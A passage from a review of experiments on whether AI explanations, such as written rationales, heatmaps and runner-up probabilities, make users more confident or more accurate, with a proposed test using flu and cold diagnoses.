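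A ceiling effect can also hide a benefit. If doctors already diagnose 98% of patients correctly, no explanation can improve their accuracy much, but it can still give them good reasons to be sure. In the two experiments where confidence rose, however, accuracy had plenty of room to improve. Participants in the three-step experiment were right about half the time, and the clinicians about 73% of the time, so a ceiling effect is not a convincing defence of those explanations. Confidence ratings have a ceiling too, and the shift planners rated theirs at 5.69 out of 7 without any explanation, which limited how much they could rise.

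Users can also be right to become more confident without changing their answers. Suppose the doctor correctly diagnoses flu but is only 60% sure, because she has not noticed the temperature reading. She then sees the fever listed in the explanation and becomes 80% sure. Her accuracy has not changed, but she has learned something relevant and can treat the patient without delay. To distinguish this from persuasion, researchers need to compare confidence in right answers with confidence in wrong ones. If confidence rises only for right answers, the explanation has informed people, but if it rises equally for both, they have become surer without getting better at recognising their mistakes.

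An explanation can persuade people to adopt the AI's answer, or it can make them more confident in the answer they already had. Marusich and colleagues found some of the first effect with neutral explanations. The results of the three-step experiment look more like the second, because overall accuracy hardly changed once people had seen the AI's answer. However, some people may have changed right answers to wrong ones while others did the reverse.

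An explanation may both persuade users and inform them. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose questions so that the AI was right 60% of the time. Participants who saw only its answer were right 48.5% of the time, while those who also saw its written explanation were right 72.5%, a significant gain.

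The explanation group agreed more often with the AI's correct answers (89.2% against 62.5%), but it was also right more often when the AI was wrong (47.5% against 27.5%). If the explanations had merely persuaded people to agree with the AI, the first figure would have risen and the second would have fallen. Participants rated their trust, not their confidence in their decisions, but if they felt surer of their answers, they had good reason to. The same kind of explanation had not helped people with visual puzzles, perhaps because a verbal argument is easier to check against a verbal question. With 20 people per group, the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

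A direct test of persuasion would show some users an explanation that contains no relevant information. If their confidence rises as much as it does for users who see real explanations, the content cannot be the cause. Amarasinghe and colleagues gave fraud analysts such irrelevant explanations, but compared their decisions rather than their confidence.

### Whether alternatives make people more or less sure

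None of these experiments tested whether adding a runner-up class, such as a second disease, profession or species, to an otherwise identical display changes how sure people are of their own decisions. Most involved only two classes, such as melanoma and mole, or true and false.

Cohen and colleagues came closest to testing this when they showed some participants the probabilities of all the answer options, but the participants rated the display instead of their own decisions. For visual puzzles, mean trust was 4.54 out of 5 for the probabilities, 3.95 for written explanations and 3.67 for heatmaps. For logic questions, it was 4.00 for the probabilities and 4.45 for ChatGPT-5's explanations. The differences in trust were not significant for either task. People who saw the probabilities also did no better on the logic questions (47.0%) than people who saw only the AI's answer.

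Xie and colleagues (2023) found that contrastive heatmaps raised people's confidence, including in one group whose accuracy did not rise above chance. But people were rating their confidence that they had matched heatmaps to labels correctly, not their confidence in a diagnosis.

The other results suggest but do not establish that people become more confident when a display supports a single answer and less confident when it also shows evidence against that answer. Confidence rose when people saw rationales for the AI's answers to visual puzzles and when dermatologists saw lists of features. It fell when people saw similar pictures from another class or the range around a forecast. The 2025 study of business processes also fits this pattern, since feature importance raised confidence and counterfactual explanations lowered it. The explanations of uncertainty in the fact-checking experiment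 do not fit, because they drew attention to conflicting evidence without lowering confidence.

A runner-up class counts against the prediction, so showing it might also lower users' confidence, though it should not always do so. A doctor who reads "flu, 60%" can already work out that the other diseases share the remaining 40%. Learning that a cold accounts for 37 of those points shows her which disease to consider next but does not make flu any less likely. If her confidence in flu falls, she may have underestimated the 40% until she saw a specific disease named, or the name may have reminded her of a symptom that fits a cold.

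Researchers could test this by showing one group of doctors "flu, 60%" with the contributing features, and another group the same display plus "cold, 37%; allergy, 3%". Each doctor would then give the percentage chance that their final diagnosis was right. The alternatives would be most useful if they lowered confidence mainly in diagnoses that turned out to be wrong. If they lowered confidence equally in all diagnoses, overconfident doctors would become better calibrated, but the others would doubt themselves without good reason.
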